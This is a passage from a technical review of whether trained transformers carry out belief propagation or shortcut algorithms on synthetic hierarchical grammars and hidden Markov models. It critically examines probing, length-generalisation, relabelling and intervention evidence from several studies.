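In the tree grammar of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, every pair of symbols belongs to some parent. The random hierarchy model has the same fixed tree shape but allows only a fraction $f=m/v^{s-1}$ of the possible groups. Doshi and colleagues use $L=4$, $s=2$, $v=16$ and $m=4$, so 64 of the 256 possible pairs are valid at each level. Sentences have 16 words, and only about one in a billion random strings of that length has a valid tree, which rules out a test on uniformly random sequences like the one for the four-symbol grammar.

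Because the rules are random, we can also calculate how correlations fade with distance. The typical squared correlation between two words falls by a factor of $m$ for every link on the path between them. If their common ancestor is one level higher, the path is two links longer, so with $m=4$ the correlation is four times weaker. Detecting it above sampling noise then takes roughly 16 times as many sentences, which is why networks learn these grammars from the bottom up.

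### Two passes to the next word

In next-word prediction, the network sees words 1 to $t$ and predicts word $t+1$. BP first passes messages up the tree, and unseen words send uniform ones. Counting levels from the words at level 0, the upward message $u^{(\ell)}$ about a node at level $\ell$ follows the same formula as in the earlier tree grammar, except that all allowed rules now have equal weight. The downward pass then follows the path from the top of the tree to word $t+1$. Let $\psi_\ell(b;a,c)$ be 1 if symbol $b$ can produce the pair $(a,c)$ and 0 otherwise. Each downward step combines the belief about a parent with the upward message from the sibling of the next node on the path:

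$$d^{(\ell-1)}(a)\;\propto\sum_{b,c}d^{(\ell)}(b)\,\psi_\ell(b;a,c)\,u^{(\ell-1)}_{\text{sib}}(c).$$

This is the formula for a left child; for a right child, $a$ and $c$ swap places in $\psi_\ell$. The last message, $d^{(0)}$, is the probability distribution of the next word. With four levels, the algorithm takes three upward steps and four downward ones. The root needs no upward message because its symbol is never observed and all root symbols are equally likely.

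A two-level grammar with three words, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows both passes. Its hidden symbols are $P$, $Q$ and $R$, with these rules:

| Hidden symbol | Can produce |
|---|---|
| $P$ | $aa$ or $bc$ |
| $Q$ | $ab$ or $ca$ |
| $R$ | $ac$ or $cb$ |

Suppose that at the top of the tree, the symbol to the right of $P$ is $Q$ or $R$ with equal probability, and never another $P$. The first three words are $b$, $c$ and $a$. The upward pass identifies the first pair as $P$. The downward pass assigns probability 0.5 each to $Q$ and $R$ as the second hidden symbol. Since the third word is $a$, the fourth must be $b$ if the symbol is $Q$ and $c$ if it is $R$, so $b$ and $c$ each have probability 0.5.

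On a fixed tree, each sibling along the path is either fully observed or completely unseen, so its message is either certain or uniform. Only the downward beliefs can lie in between, as the one about $Q$ and $R$ does, so BP never has to multiply two uncertain messages into a stronger belief. Next-word prediction on these grammars shares this limitation with the masked-leaf task on full trees.

### Collapsing the downward pass

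A network doesn't have to form the belief about $Q$ and $R$ at all. It could learn directly that a first pair of type $P$ followed by the word $a$ leads to $b$ or $c$ with equal probability. In general, each downward message is a function of the previous one and a sibling's message. Substituting these functions into one another removes all the intermediate beliefs and leaves

$$d^{(0)}=F\big(u_0,u_1,\dots,u_{L-1}\big),$$

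where $u_\ell$ is the upward message from the sibling at level $\ell$. To predict word 16, for example, $F$ takes word 15, the parent of words 13 and 14, the top symbol of words 9 to 12 and the top symbol of words 1 to 8. With 16 symbols per level, there are at most 65,536 combinations of these inputs. That is many fewer than the number of possible sentences, which is about 17 billion.

The four-layer construction for masked leaves also avoided a separate downward pass, but it did so by multiplying matrices together on the way up. The shortcut instead combines the upward messages after all of them have been computed.

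Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, show that this works in a transformer by constructing one whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the sentence length. According to Doshi and colleagues, a single final block in this construction carries out the whole downward computation. Zhou, Wang and Yang also trained standard transformers on next-word prediction. The trained networks closely matched the grammar's next-word distribution, and their predictions and internal representations resembled those of the construction. Early layers collected local patterns, and later layers combined them into a compact summary.

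Doshi and colleagues count $L+1$ steps for the shortcut, or five for their trees, compared with $2L-1=7$ for full BP. (Replacing four downward steps with one seems to leave four steps, and they don't say what the fifth is.) The exact number matters less than the fact that the shortcut skips the intermediate downward beliefs. If the network uses the shortcut, it computes no belief about the next word's parent or grandparent that a probe could find or an intervention could change.

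The shortcut comes from substituting the BP equations into each other, so it gives the same output as full BP on every input. Both algorithms would therefore score the same on the filtered-tree tests of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, and only evidence from inside the network can show which one it uses.

### Reading the messages from the activations

Doshi and colleagues looked for that evidence using their theoretical network, which runs full BP at one step per layer. Its first three layers collect the upward messages $u^{(1)}$, $u^{(2)}$ and $u^{(3)}$. Each later layer adds one downward message and no longer needs one of the upward ones.

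What happens to an upward message after its use is a separate choice. The network could delete it at once, but a transformer's layers add to the residual stream, so deleting something requires a layer to compute its negative and add that. Leaving it in place costs nothing unless it interferes with later steps. Doshi and colleagues therefore multiply each used message by a factor $\gamma$ at every subsequent step. Deletion corresponds to $\gamma=0$ and permanent storage to $\gamma=1$. With $\gamma=1/2$, the second half of the theoretical network looks like this:

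| Layer | Downward message | Weight of $u^{(1)}$ | Weight of $u^{(2)}$ | Weight of $u^{(3)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $d^{(3)}$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | $d^{(2)}$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 6 | $d^{(1)}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 7 | $d^{(0)}$ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

They then fitted a linear map from each layer of a trained eight-layer transformer to each layer of the theoretical network and recorded the mean squared error. The resulting grid of errors shows which transformer layers contain which BP quantities. A low error alone could be misleading, because neighbouring theoretical layers share most of their content. For comparison, they made a second grid by predicting the theoretical network's layers from one another.

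The two grids look alike, more so for $\gamma=1/2$ than for $\gamma=0$. This makes sense if messages remain in the transformer after they are used. When the theoretical network deletes a message, its later layers can no longer predict the earlier layers that contained it, but the transformer's still can.

The regression is less suited to measuring how fast messages fade, because a linear map can undo any rescaling. It can be used to distinguish deletion from fading, but hardly to distinguish fading from permanent storage. To separate those two, Doshi and colleagues compared how similar the networks' representations of translated sentences are at each layer. This measure depends on distances, so a faded message counts for less. Intermediate values of $\gamma$ fitted best on this measure too.

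These results go further than the probes on masked-leaf networks, which were used only to find the symbols of ancestors. From the fourth layer on, the theoretical network also contains downward beliefs, which distinguish full BP from the shortcut. However, the published errors are for whole layers, not individual messages, so part of the good fit may come from upward messages, which both algorithms compute. Separate errors for $d^{(1)}$, $d^{(2)}$ and $d^{(3)}$ would be stronger evidence, as would an experiment that changes one of these quantities and observes the prediction, but the study includes neither.

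One further prediction of the theory did hold up. If each layer keeps old messages and adds a new one, subtracting everything linearly predictable from the previous layer should isolate the new message. In the first half of the network, the new messages are increasingly abstract and therefore more similar across languages. The subtraction did make the representations of translated sentences more similar there, in both the trained and the theoretical networks. It had the same effect in most layers of two large language models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on translated proceedings of the European Parliament. This supports the idea that these models accumulate abstract information over layers, but the result isn't specific to BP.

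### Data and language mixing decide which algorithm appears

The translated sentences come from the pairs of artificial languages that share their upper grammar rules. To produce a translation pair, the generator draws the shared upper part of the tree once and completes it with each language's own rules and symbols. Some training sentences also mix the two languages, because the generator replaces each language-specific block with its counterpart from the other language with probability $\varepsilon$. If the languages differ in the lower two of the four levels, a sentence has four such blocks, so about 34% of sentences are mixed at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

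If the network runs full BP, its representations of translations should be most similar in the middle layers, because the downward pass then returns to language-specific symbols. If it uses the shortcut, the upward pass continues until just before the end, so the similarity should peak in the second-to-last layer.

Doshi and colleagues measure similarity with a quantity called information imbalance. For each of $N=2{,}048$ sentence pairs, they find the sentence $j(n)$ whose representation in language A is closest to that of sentence $n$. They then check how close the translations of the two sentences are in language B, by recording the rank $r_B$ of $j(n)$ among the neighbours of $n$:

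$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_B\big(n,j(n)\big).$$

If the closest neighbours are the same in both languages, $\Delta$ is close to 0. If the two sets of representations are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is about 1. $\Delta$ is computed in both directions and averaged.

In networks trained without mixed sentences, the similarity profile matches the five-step shortcut better than full BP. In networks trained on about a million sentences, the peak moves from near the end to the middle as $\varepsilon$ increases, as full BP predicts. Doshi and colleagues then trained separate networks for many combinations of $\varepsilon$ and training-set size, and found that more mixing and more data each favour the two-pass pattern of full BP.

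They suggest that mixed sentences favour an explicit downward pass because the network has to determine which language's rules apply to each block. This is plausible, but the shortcut could in principle handle mixed sentences too, since $F$ exists for them. The explanation must therefore depend on which method is easier to learn, and the experiments don't test that directly.

The effect of training set size is especially informative because networks trained at the same mixing rate have the same optimal predictions to learn. If more data moves the similarity peak to the middle, a change in the target function can't be the cause, though a network trained on less data may also be less accurate.

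One complication is that linear probes begin to transfer between languages at about the same point. Doshi and colleagues trained probes to read a shared hidden symbol from sentences in language A and applied them unchanged to language B. The probes failed on networks trained without mixed sentences, even though the representations had similar shapes in the two languages. With mixing, the probes began to work once the training set reached a size roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. This would be expected if the network needs a certain number of mixed examples to represent the symbol along the same direction in both languages.

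The switch between algorithms happens close to this boundary. In principle, the shared directions could move the similarity peak without a change of algorithm, but Doshi and colleagues report that shared directions have little effect on their similarity measure. Still, the position of the peak is a single number per network, and probing for downward beliefs on each side of the boundary would be a more direct check.

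### Loss plateaus and depth-limited BP

Before a network reaches either algorithm, it goes through stages in which it has learned only the lower rules of the grammar. Researchers model these stages with depth-limited BP, which runs the same updates as ordinary BP but treats all rules above a chosen level, including forbidden ones, as equally likely. The messages above that level are therefore uniform and uninformative.

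In the example with $P$, $Q$ and $R$, depth-limited BP with only the lower rules wouldn't account for the fact that $P$ can't follow $P$. It would give $a$, $b$ and $c$ a probability of 1/3 each, for an expected loss of 1.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for full BP.

Doshi and colleagues find that the test loss of their transformers falls in steps as the training set grows, with plateaus at the values for depth-limited BP. Parley gives formulas for the plateaus that appear over the course of a single training run. In Parley's main grammar, each level has eight symbols, $f$ is 1/4, and the test sentences come from a three-level tree in which every node has three children. The network predicts the last of 27 words. The formulas then give approximately these losses:

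| Knowledge the prediction uses | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| None (uniform guess) | 2.08 |
| The two preceding words, with the tree shape uncertain | 1.21 |
| The two preceding words, with the tree shape known | 0.69 |
| The lower two levels of rules | 0.35 |
| All three levels of rules | 0.26 |

The top level of the grammar reduces the loss by only 0.09 nats, so a network that doesn't use it could still appear to predict well. Testing for this requires comparing the network with the exact optimum.

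The plateaus show which rules a network has learned but not which algorithm it uses, because limiting the shortcut to the same rules gives the same predictions and losses. In a related case from Parley's results, networks trained on one fixed tree shape and networks trained on many shapes reach nearly identical final losses on the same test sentences, but their layers are organised very differently.

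### Trees of varying shape

A fixed tree makes the shortcut easy because the position in the sentence determines where each sibling's message is. For example, the top symbol of words 1 to 8 is always available at word 8. Phrases in natural sentences vary in length, so the network first has to locate their boundaries.

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extends the random hierarchy model by giving each node either two or three children, so the tree's shape can vary between sentences. With three levels, sentences have 8 to 27 words, and there are 1,872 possible tree shapes. BP on a fixed tree is no longer enough, and the optimal method is the inside-outside algorithm, which sums over the possible shapes.

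The parameter $f$, the fraction of pairs and triples that the rules allow, controls ambiguity. A rule may produce the triple $abc$, but the same three words can also arise when one phrase ends in $a$ and the next is the pair $bc$. At moderate values of $f$, such local ambiguities are common, but the rest of the sentence nearly always rules out all but one tree. When $f$ is above about 3/8, whole sentences can have several valid trees.

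The upward pass then finds many phrases that aren't there. In Parley's grammar, with $f=1/4$, roughly a quarter of neighbouring pairs that don't belong together look like valid phrases. To discard them, the network needs the wider context supplied by the outside recursion, the counterpart of the downward pass.

The early plateaus in Parley's experiment show how a network begins to do this. At a loss of 1.21 nats, it cannot determine whether the last three words form a phrase or only the last two do. The loss falls to 0.69 nats when the three words before them become readable as a phrase in the activations. Recognising that phrase lets the network locate the start of the final one.

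The evidence from trained networks favours the two-pass version. On languages with varying tree shapes, Doshi and colleagues find that translations are most similar in the middle layers, whether the languages share one, two or three of the four levels. In Parley's deeper networks, the highest hidden symbol becomes readable around the middle. Predictions that use all three levels need more of the later layers than predictions that use two, as expected if the downward pass has more levels to cover.

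*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a grammar that imitates some features of real text, with paragraphs, questions and statements. Distances in the parse tree are easier to read from layers 5 to 10 than from earlier or later layers. This fits a two-pass algorithm, but the paper doesn't compare the network with inside-outside.

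Doshi and colleagues say that grammars with varying shapes "require" the full two-pass computation. Their experiment shows that trained networks have the expected similarity profile, which is a weaker claim. Parley's three-layer networks failed even with wider vectors, which suggests that depth matters, but Parley conjectures that four layers would be enough for a three-level grammar. Going up three levels and back down at one level per layer would take six layers, so a four-layer network would have to combine some of the steps.

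Network depth may also explain some of the difference in organisation between networks trained on fixed and varying trees. Parley's layer-by-layer results for fixed trees come from a three-layer network, and those for varying trees come from networks with six or twelve layers. Training a six-layer network on the fixed tree would show how much of the difference is due to depth.

The question Khalighinejad and colleagues raised about ambiguity also remains partly open. Parley and colleagues studied root classification at high ambiguity, with $f$ at 0.6 and 0.8, and found that convolutional networks, an older design that combines neighbouring inputs layer by layer, reached the lowest possible loss. They trained transformers only on grammars with little ambiguity, where the amount of data needed grew as $v^2$, as a theory based on local correlations predicted. At $f=1/4$ with three levels, the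 predicted growth is much faster, $v^5$, and they confirmed it only for convolutional networks.

### What the shifted-data tests cover

Parley's experiment includes a test on shifted data. The networks train on sentences of all shapes, with two and three children equally likely at each branching node, and the test uses only trees in which every branching node has three children. These trees have 13 branching nodes, so they make up $2^{-13}$ of the training data, or one sentence in 8,192. Networks with six or more layers still come close to the optimal loss on these sentences.

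The network saw the test shape more often in training than Parley suggests by describing it as practically unseen. The final checkpoint comes after about two million training steps with 128 new sentences each, or 268 million sentences. About 33,000 of these would have had the test shape. But the grammar can generate more than $10^{16}$ sentences of that shape, so the network can't have memorised the answers. The test is good evidence that the network generalises to new sentences of a rare shape, but it doesn't show whether the network could handle a shape missing from training altogether.

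A test on new tree shapes could reveal that a network assumes a fixed tree, because its predictions would be wrong. But the test wouldn't distinguish the shortcut from ordinary BP on that tree, since both assume that phrases end in the same places.

Doshi and colleagues applied their probes to a language the probes hadn't been trained on, but the network had been trained on both languages. They didn't compare the network's predictions with BP's on data from a distribution the network hadn't been trained on.

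*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) tests the random hierarchy model under more varied conditions. In Liu's grammars, rule frequencies at some levels follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few rules are very common and most are rare. The tests cover training sentences, ordinary held-out sentences, new combinations of known rules, and a "transfer" condition that changes which levels have these unequal frequencies.

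The main results are scores for how strongly each layer's attention depends on the tree relationships between words. In networks that predict the next word, the first layer's score rises from 0.24 on new rule combinations to 0.51 in the transfer condition. In networks that predict masked words, the last layer scores about 0.5 in both conditions. These scores measure variation in attention, not prediction accuracy, so the similar transfer scores don't establish Liu's interpretation that the two kinds of network perform comparably.

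Liu doesn't compare the networks with BP, although the transfer condition is well suited to that comparison. The rules stay the same and only their frequencies change, so BP with the training frequencies could serve as a mismatched oracle, as in the filtered-tree tests.

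## Many hidden Markov models: tests on longer sequences and relabelled states

In the tree and grammar experiments, each network learned a single probabilistic model, so training could build that model's parameters into the weights. BP works for any tree-shaped model, given its parameters. Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested whether a transformer can do the same for hidden Markov models, where the forward sweep of BP is the forward algorithm. They used artificial tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", where they can compute the exact probabilities and a network can't succeed by memorising.

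### A new model for every sequence

Each HMM has five hidden states and five symbols. A table $T$ holds the transition probabilities and a table $E$ the emission probabilities. The researchers draw each of the five rows in both tables independently and uniformly from all probability distributions over five outcomes.

Each sequence begins with a ten-token header that encodes the two tables, presumably one token per row. The symbols follow, and after each one the network outputs a probability for every hidden state. The reference answer is the belief that the forward algorithm computes using the header's tables.

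Training sequences have 20 symbols. Each of the 100,000 training steps uses 64 new HMMs, so the network is trained on 6.4 million HMMs, each seen only once. Memorising one of them is useless, because the next header describes a different HMM, under which the same 20 symbols imply different beliefs. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that there are more than $10^{40}$ distinguishable HMMs, which corresponds to about ten values for each of the 40 free numbers in the tables.

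A network with accurate beliefs must therefore use the header. It could still use an approximate method, such as reading the tables correctly but basing its beliefs on only the last few symbols.

### Two error figures for one task

The researchers measure how closely the network's output agrees with the exact belief by comparing their entropies. The entropy of a belief $p$ is $-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$, which is 0 bits when one state is certain and 2.32 bits when all five are equally likely. For the network with 2.68 million parameters, the two entropies differ by 0.000075 bits on average on sequences of the training length. Five training runs from different random starting weights gave nearly the same error curves.

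A later version of the paper compares architectures and reports a transformer error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. Aggarwal and colleagues say the comparison uses a smaller model, matched in size to the other architectures, while the better result comes from a model optimised for the task. But the supposedly smaller model has 2.7 million parameters, so size can't be the reason. The gap remains unexplained, though a difference in shape or training may be responsible.

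The shape of the more accurate network is also uncertain. The paper lists nine layers, vectors of 256 entries and 1,024 hidden units per feed-forward layer, which implies about 7.1 million weights. A network with six layers and vectors of 192 entries, which the paper uses for another task, would have about 2.65 million.

The header leaves out the distribution of the first hidden state. If this distribution varied between HMMs, the oracle would use information that the network doesn't receive, and their entropies after the first symbol would typically differ by a few tenths of a bit. But the reported error averages 0.000075 bits over 20 positions, so it can be at most 0.0015 bits at any one position. This accuracy is possible only if the starting distribution is the same, or nearly the same, for every HMM.

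### Entropy is a weak measure of agreement

Matching the exact entropy at every position is necessary for correct Bayesian inference but not sufficient, because many incorrect beliefs have the same entropy as the correct one. For example, a belief of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and so does the reverse. With five states, reordering the same five probabilities can give up to 120 different beliefs with the same entropy. Aggarwal and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that a network performs correct inference "if and only if" its entropy follows the exact entropy at every position.

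Training makes such a gross mix-up unlikely, since the loss penalises a network for giving the correct state a low probability. Smaller errors are more realistic. Entropy barely changes near an even split, so a belief of 0.505 instead of the correct 0.5 changes the entropy by only 0.00007 bits. The headline figure is therefore compatible with probability errors of half a percentage point.

In the paper's other main task, the network sees examples of a random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols and predicts the next output. Its entropy error is 0.003 bits, but Aggarwal and colleagues give a bound of 3% for the total variation distance, the share of probability on the wrong outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on each input, which Garnier-Brun and colleagues used for their trees, is a stricter test than entropy.

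### Following a long sequence with a fixed number of layers

Each update in the forward algorithm needs the result of the previous one, and a transformer's positions exchange information only once per layer. A nine-layer network can therefore carry out at most nine such updates in a row, too few even for the training sequences. If it tracks 20 or 50 symbols accurately, it must be using another method.

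One possibility is to multiply the updates together before applying them to a belief. For each symbol $o$, the update is a matrix with entries $M_o(j,i)=E(o\mid j)\,T(j\mid i)$, and the belief after $t$ symbols is

$$\alpha_t\;\propto\;M_{o_t}\cdots M_{o_2}M_{o_1}\pi_0,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the distribution of the state before the first update. The grouping of the products doesn't matter. One layer can combine neighbouring matrices into pairs, the next can combine pairs into blocks of four, and so on. This is the same kind of reordering that let the hand-built tree network avoid a downward pass. It needs 25 numbers per block where a belief needs five.

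The two-state HMM from the introduction, with a probability of 0.1 for both kinds of flip, shows how this works. With state 1 listed first, the matrices for symbols 1 and 0 are

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.09\\0.01&0.09\end{pmatrix},\quad M_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.01\\0.09&0.81\end{pmatrix},\quad M_0M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.073&0.009\\0.081&0.081\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product covers a 1 followed by a 0. Applying it to a belief of 0.9 in state 1 gives 0.0666 and 0.081, which rescale to a belief of 0.451. Two ordinary updates give the same answer.

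Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) prove in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* that $L$ layers of this kind can cover $2^L$ symbols, so six layers are enough for 50. With five states, their construction needs vectors of 56 entries and 550 hidden units per feed-forward layer, both fewer than in the network of Aggarwal and colleagues. But the construction has the matrices of one HMM built in, whereas that network would first have to assemble them from the header. For HMMs with random transitions, the construction also needs very precise numbers and extra feed-forward layers for the final rescaling.

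A transformer could also ignore old symbols. In the two-state example, starting from a belief of 0.1 instead of 0.9 gives 0.160 instead of 0.451 after two symbols, so the difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.29. It usually shrinks even faster in random five-state HMMs. A rough estimate, which leaves out the effect of the symbols, is that each transition reduces the difference to about $1/\sqrt5$, or 45%, of its previous size, so less than one ten-thousandth remains after 12 transitions.

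A network could therefore go back only about a dozen symbols, start the calculation there from an uninformed belief, and still come very close to the exact answer. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a predictor with such a limited window in a small transformer trained on a single HMM.

### The length test

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the network on sequences 1.5 and 2.5 times as long as the training sequences. They also trained a variant without attention in its top two layers. The table gives the average entropy error in bits.

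| Symbols in the sequence | Full network | No attention in top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The variant shows why the test is useful. At the training length, its error looks small, but on longer sequences its beliefs are useless. (Its averages imply an error of about 3.6 bits at positions 31 to 50, more than is possible for two beliefs over five states, so its output probably also gave probability to tokens that don't stand for states.)

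The full network does far better. Aggarwal and colleagues report that its error grows smoothly, without a jump at position 20. They regard this as strong evidence that the network has learned a recursive step that works at any position, and they attribute the growth to accumulating numerical errors.

The error grows more steeply than the averages in the table suggest, because they include the first 20 positions. If the errors at those positions don't depend on what comes later, the average error is about 0.037 bits at positions 21 to 30 and 0.053 bits at positions 31 to 50. These errors are roughly 500 and 700 times as large as the average within the training length. The rise starts about where training stopped, though a curve can rise this much without a visible jump.

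Accumulating errors are also a poor explanation for the results on these HMMs. In the forward algorithm, the effect of old errors fades along with that of old evidence. If every step added an error of size $\varepsilon$ and 45% of the previous error survived, the total would never exceed about $1.8\varepsilon$. A network that repeated the same slightly inaccurate step would therefore reach a stable error within a few symbols, well before position 20. The steep growth in error after position 20 suggests that the network's computation changes at later positions.

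The position information may be the cause. The network learns a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the training length. The network may have a method that would work at any position but be unable to locate the right symbols in longer sequences. Testing a network that encodes the distance between symbols instead of their absolute positions could separate this problem from the lack of a general method.

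The network's errors on long sequences are much smaller than the 0.4-bit errors of the architectures that failed the task, so most of what it learned carries over to them. But this result isn't evidence for a recursive step over a window. A method that always uses the last dozen symbols would also work at position 50, since earlier symbols matter little.

Longer sequences are a harder test when the state depends on every symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers on 19 automata, machines whose state changes in a fixed way with each symbol. The best networks had over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the training length, 100 symbols. The researchers tested two of the tasks on longer sequences, and accuracy fell sharply on both. One was parity, which requires tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Liu and colleagues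 suggest that the network counts the 1s and then converts the count to odd or even, which fails for counts that were rare or absent in training.

For HMMs, the equivalent would be hidden states that rarely change. With two states and a flip probability of 0.01, 55% of the difference between two starting beliefs remains after 30 transitions if the symbols reveal little. The forward algorithm works unchanged on such an HMM, but a method that used only the last dozen symbols would make visible errors.

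### The relabelling test

The numbers attached to hidden states are arbitrary. If $\sigma$ is a permutation of the five states, then the tables

$$T'_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}=T_{ij},\qquad E'_{\sigma(i)o}=E_{io}$$

describe the same process under new labels, and the forward algorithm gives the same beliefs in a different order. Aggarwal and colleagues relabelled test HMMs in this way and found almost no change in the network's entropy error. They interpret this as evidence that the network carries out Bayesian filtering and doesn't attach meanings to particular state numbers.

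However, relabelled HMMs still follow the training distribution. The researchers draw all rows independently from the same distribution, which treats the five outcomes alike, so each HMM is exactly as likely as any of its 120 relabelled versions. Any network with a low average error on fresh HMMs will therefore have an equally low average error on relabelled ones.

The researchers compare each HMM with its own relabelled version, which can reveal differences in error that averages would hide. This adds little when nearly all errors are tiny, because the differences between them are tiny too. Using entropy as the measure weakens the test further, because reordering a belief's probabilities doesn't change its entropy. A network that assigned the right probabilities to the wrong states after relabelling would still pass.

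Relabelling is a much harder test if the labels had a fixed meaning in training. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a 25-million-parameter network on examples of functions on the numbers 0 to 15. Each function either adds a constant, wrapping around after 15, or is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The network's entropy error was 0.008 bits, but it rose to 1.42 bits when the researchers replaced the numbers with randomly assigned labels and supplied a header that gave their order. An exact method that used the header would have been unaffected. The test clearly goes beyond the training data, but the network's failure isn't surprising, because it had never needed such a header in training.

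Researchers could build a similar test for HMMs by training a network only on HMMs in which state 1 is the most persistent, then testing it with the labels permuted. They could also combine the header of one HMM with symbols from another. The forward algorithm run with the header's tables would then be a mismatched oracle, like $\mathrm{BP}_0$ on filtered trees, and its errors would be specific enough to look for in the network's output.

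### Other architectures

In the comparison where the transformer has an error of 0.049 bits, Mamba's error is 0.024. Mamba is a recurrent network, so it processes symbols in order and carries a state forward, and the input controls what that state retains. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, has an error of 0.411 bits, and a plain feed-forward network that receives all the tokens so far as one long input has an error of 0.40. Mamba beats the transformer only when the transformer's error is taken to be the unexplained 0.049, because Mamba's error is 320 times the transformer's lower figure of 0.000075.

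Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs, as trained here, can accumulate evidence about something fixed but can't update a belief about a hidden state that changes. However, Hu and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks learned faster than transformers and were at least as accurate on every type of HMM they tried. They trained each network on a single HMM, so the network could store that HMM's parameters in its weights. Aggarwal and colleagues' LSTM had to store 50 probabilities from the header and use them at every step. Its failure may therefore have more to do with storing and retrieving those probabilities than with updating a belief.

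### Evidence from inside the network

Aggarwal and colleagues propose that attention retrieves the information needed for each update, feed-forward layers do the arithmetic, and the residual stream holds the belief. Much of their evidence, including the plots of attention narrowing to the remaining possibilities, comes from the one-to-one mapping task.

For the HMM network, they report that the first layer's key vectors are closer to perpendicular than random vectors. The average absolute cosine between two keys is 0.061, compared with 0.079 for random vectors, where 0 means perpendicular. This would help attention tell tokens apart, but it is weak evidence of what the network computes from them. They also find that removing any single layer increases the error more than tenfold, as one would expect in any small network with no spare layers, whatever its method.

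Another test uses linear probes to predict the entropy of the exact belief from the activations before and after each part of a layer. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers do most of the updating. The figure is hard to check because its caption describes both negative and positive values as improvements. The forward algorithm also does not compute entropy, so showing that the network's state matches the algorithm's would require probes for the five probabilities in $\alpha_t$, or for the matrix products if the network combines updates in blocks.

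Such probes could also distinguish the possible methods. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State? (2025)*, if a network combines blocks, a probe after layer $l$ should find the correct state at only about the first $2^l$ positions. If the network updated its belief one symbol per layer, the belief would become readable at only one more position with each layer. If it used a fixed window, the belief should become readable at about the same layer for all positions beyond the window's length.

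## One hidden Markov model: tracked beliefs or a window of recent symbols

When all the training sequences come from a single HMM, a network can store that HMM's tables in its weights instead of reading them from its input, as a network trained on many HMMs must. It then only has to combine the symbols seen so far. The forward algorithm does this by updating a belief about the hidden state with each new symbol. Researchers have found such beliefs in the activations of trained transformers, but they have also found a network that seems to use only the last six to eight symbols.

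### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The work on beliefs began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. Their main example is an HMM called "mess3", which has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three symbols with the same names. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

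A belief over three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, called the belief simplex. At each corner one state is certain, and at the centre all three are equally likely. If the belief starts at the centre, a first symbol A raises the probability of state A to 0.85. A second A raises it to 0.975, while a B lowers it to 0.36 and gives state B a probability of 0.59. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole, because every symbol maps the triangle into a smaller region of itself.

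Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to map its 64-entry final vectors to the exact beliefs. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. It vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

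These sequences are ten symbols long, so there are only 59,049 of them. The network processed 64 million sequences in training, so each one appeared more than a thousand times on average, which leaves no new sequences to test it on. Such short sequences also make it impossible to tell whether a network uses the whole history or only the last eight or so symbols.

Another difficulty is that in mess3 the belief is almost the same as the prediction. If the belief in state A is $b_A$, the probability that the next symbol is A is $0.114+0.659\,b_A$. The belief can therefore be calculated from the predictions of any network that predicts well.

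Shai and colleagues addressed this with a harder process, random-random-XOR. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, then repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the groups of three begin can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. For example, the next bit is random both at the start of a group and after its first bit, but the bit after that is random only in the first case.

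The network preserved these distinctions. Distances between its representations correlated much better with distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) than with distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2=0.31$). But the regression recovered the whole belief only when it used the vectors from all layers together.

This is good evidence that the network retains information it will need later. The network's state matches the beliefs, but this does not establish that the network updates them with the same algorithm. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates.

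### Readable beliefs and used beliefs

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) intervened on the mess3 network of Shai and colleagues. They fitted a linear probe for the belief, shifted the final vector so that the probe would output a different belief, and checked whether the network's predicted probabilities changed accordingly.

Interventions based on ordinary linear regression, the kind of probe Shai and colleagues had used, barely changed the output. Emneby and colleagues then tried ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They also fitted a two-dimensional subspace directly to the results of interventions, regardless of how well the belief could be read from it. The table gives mean squared errors.

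| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
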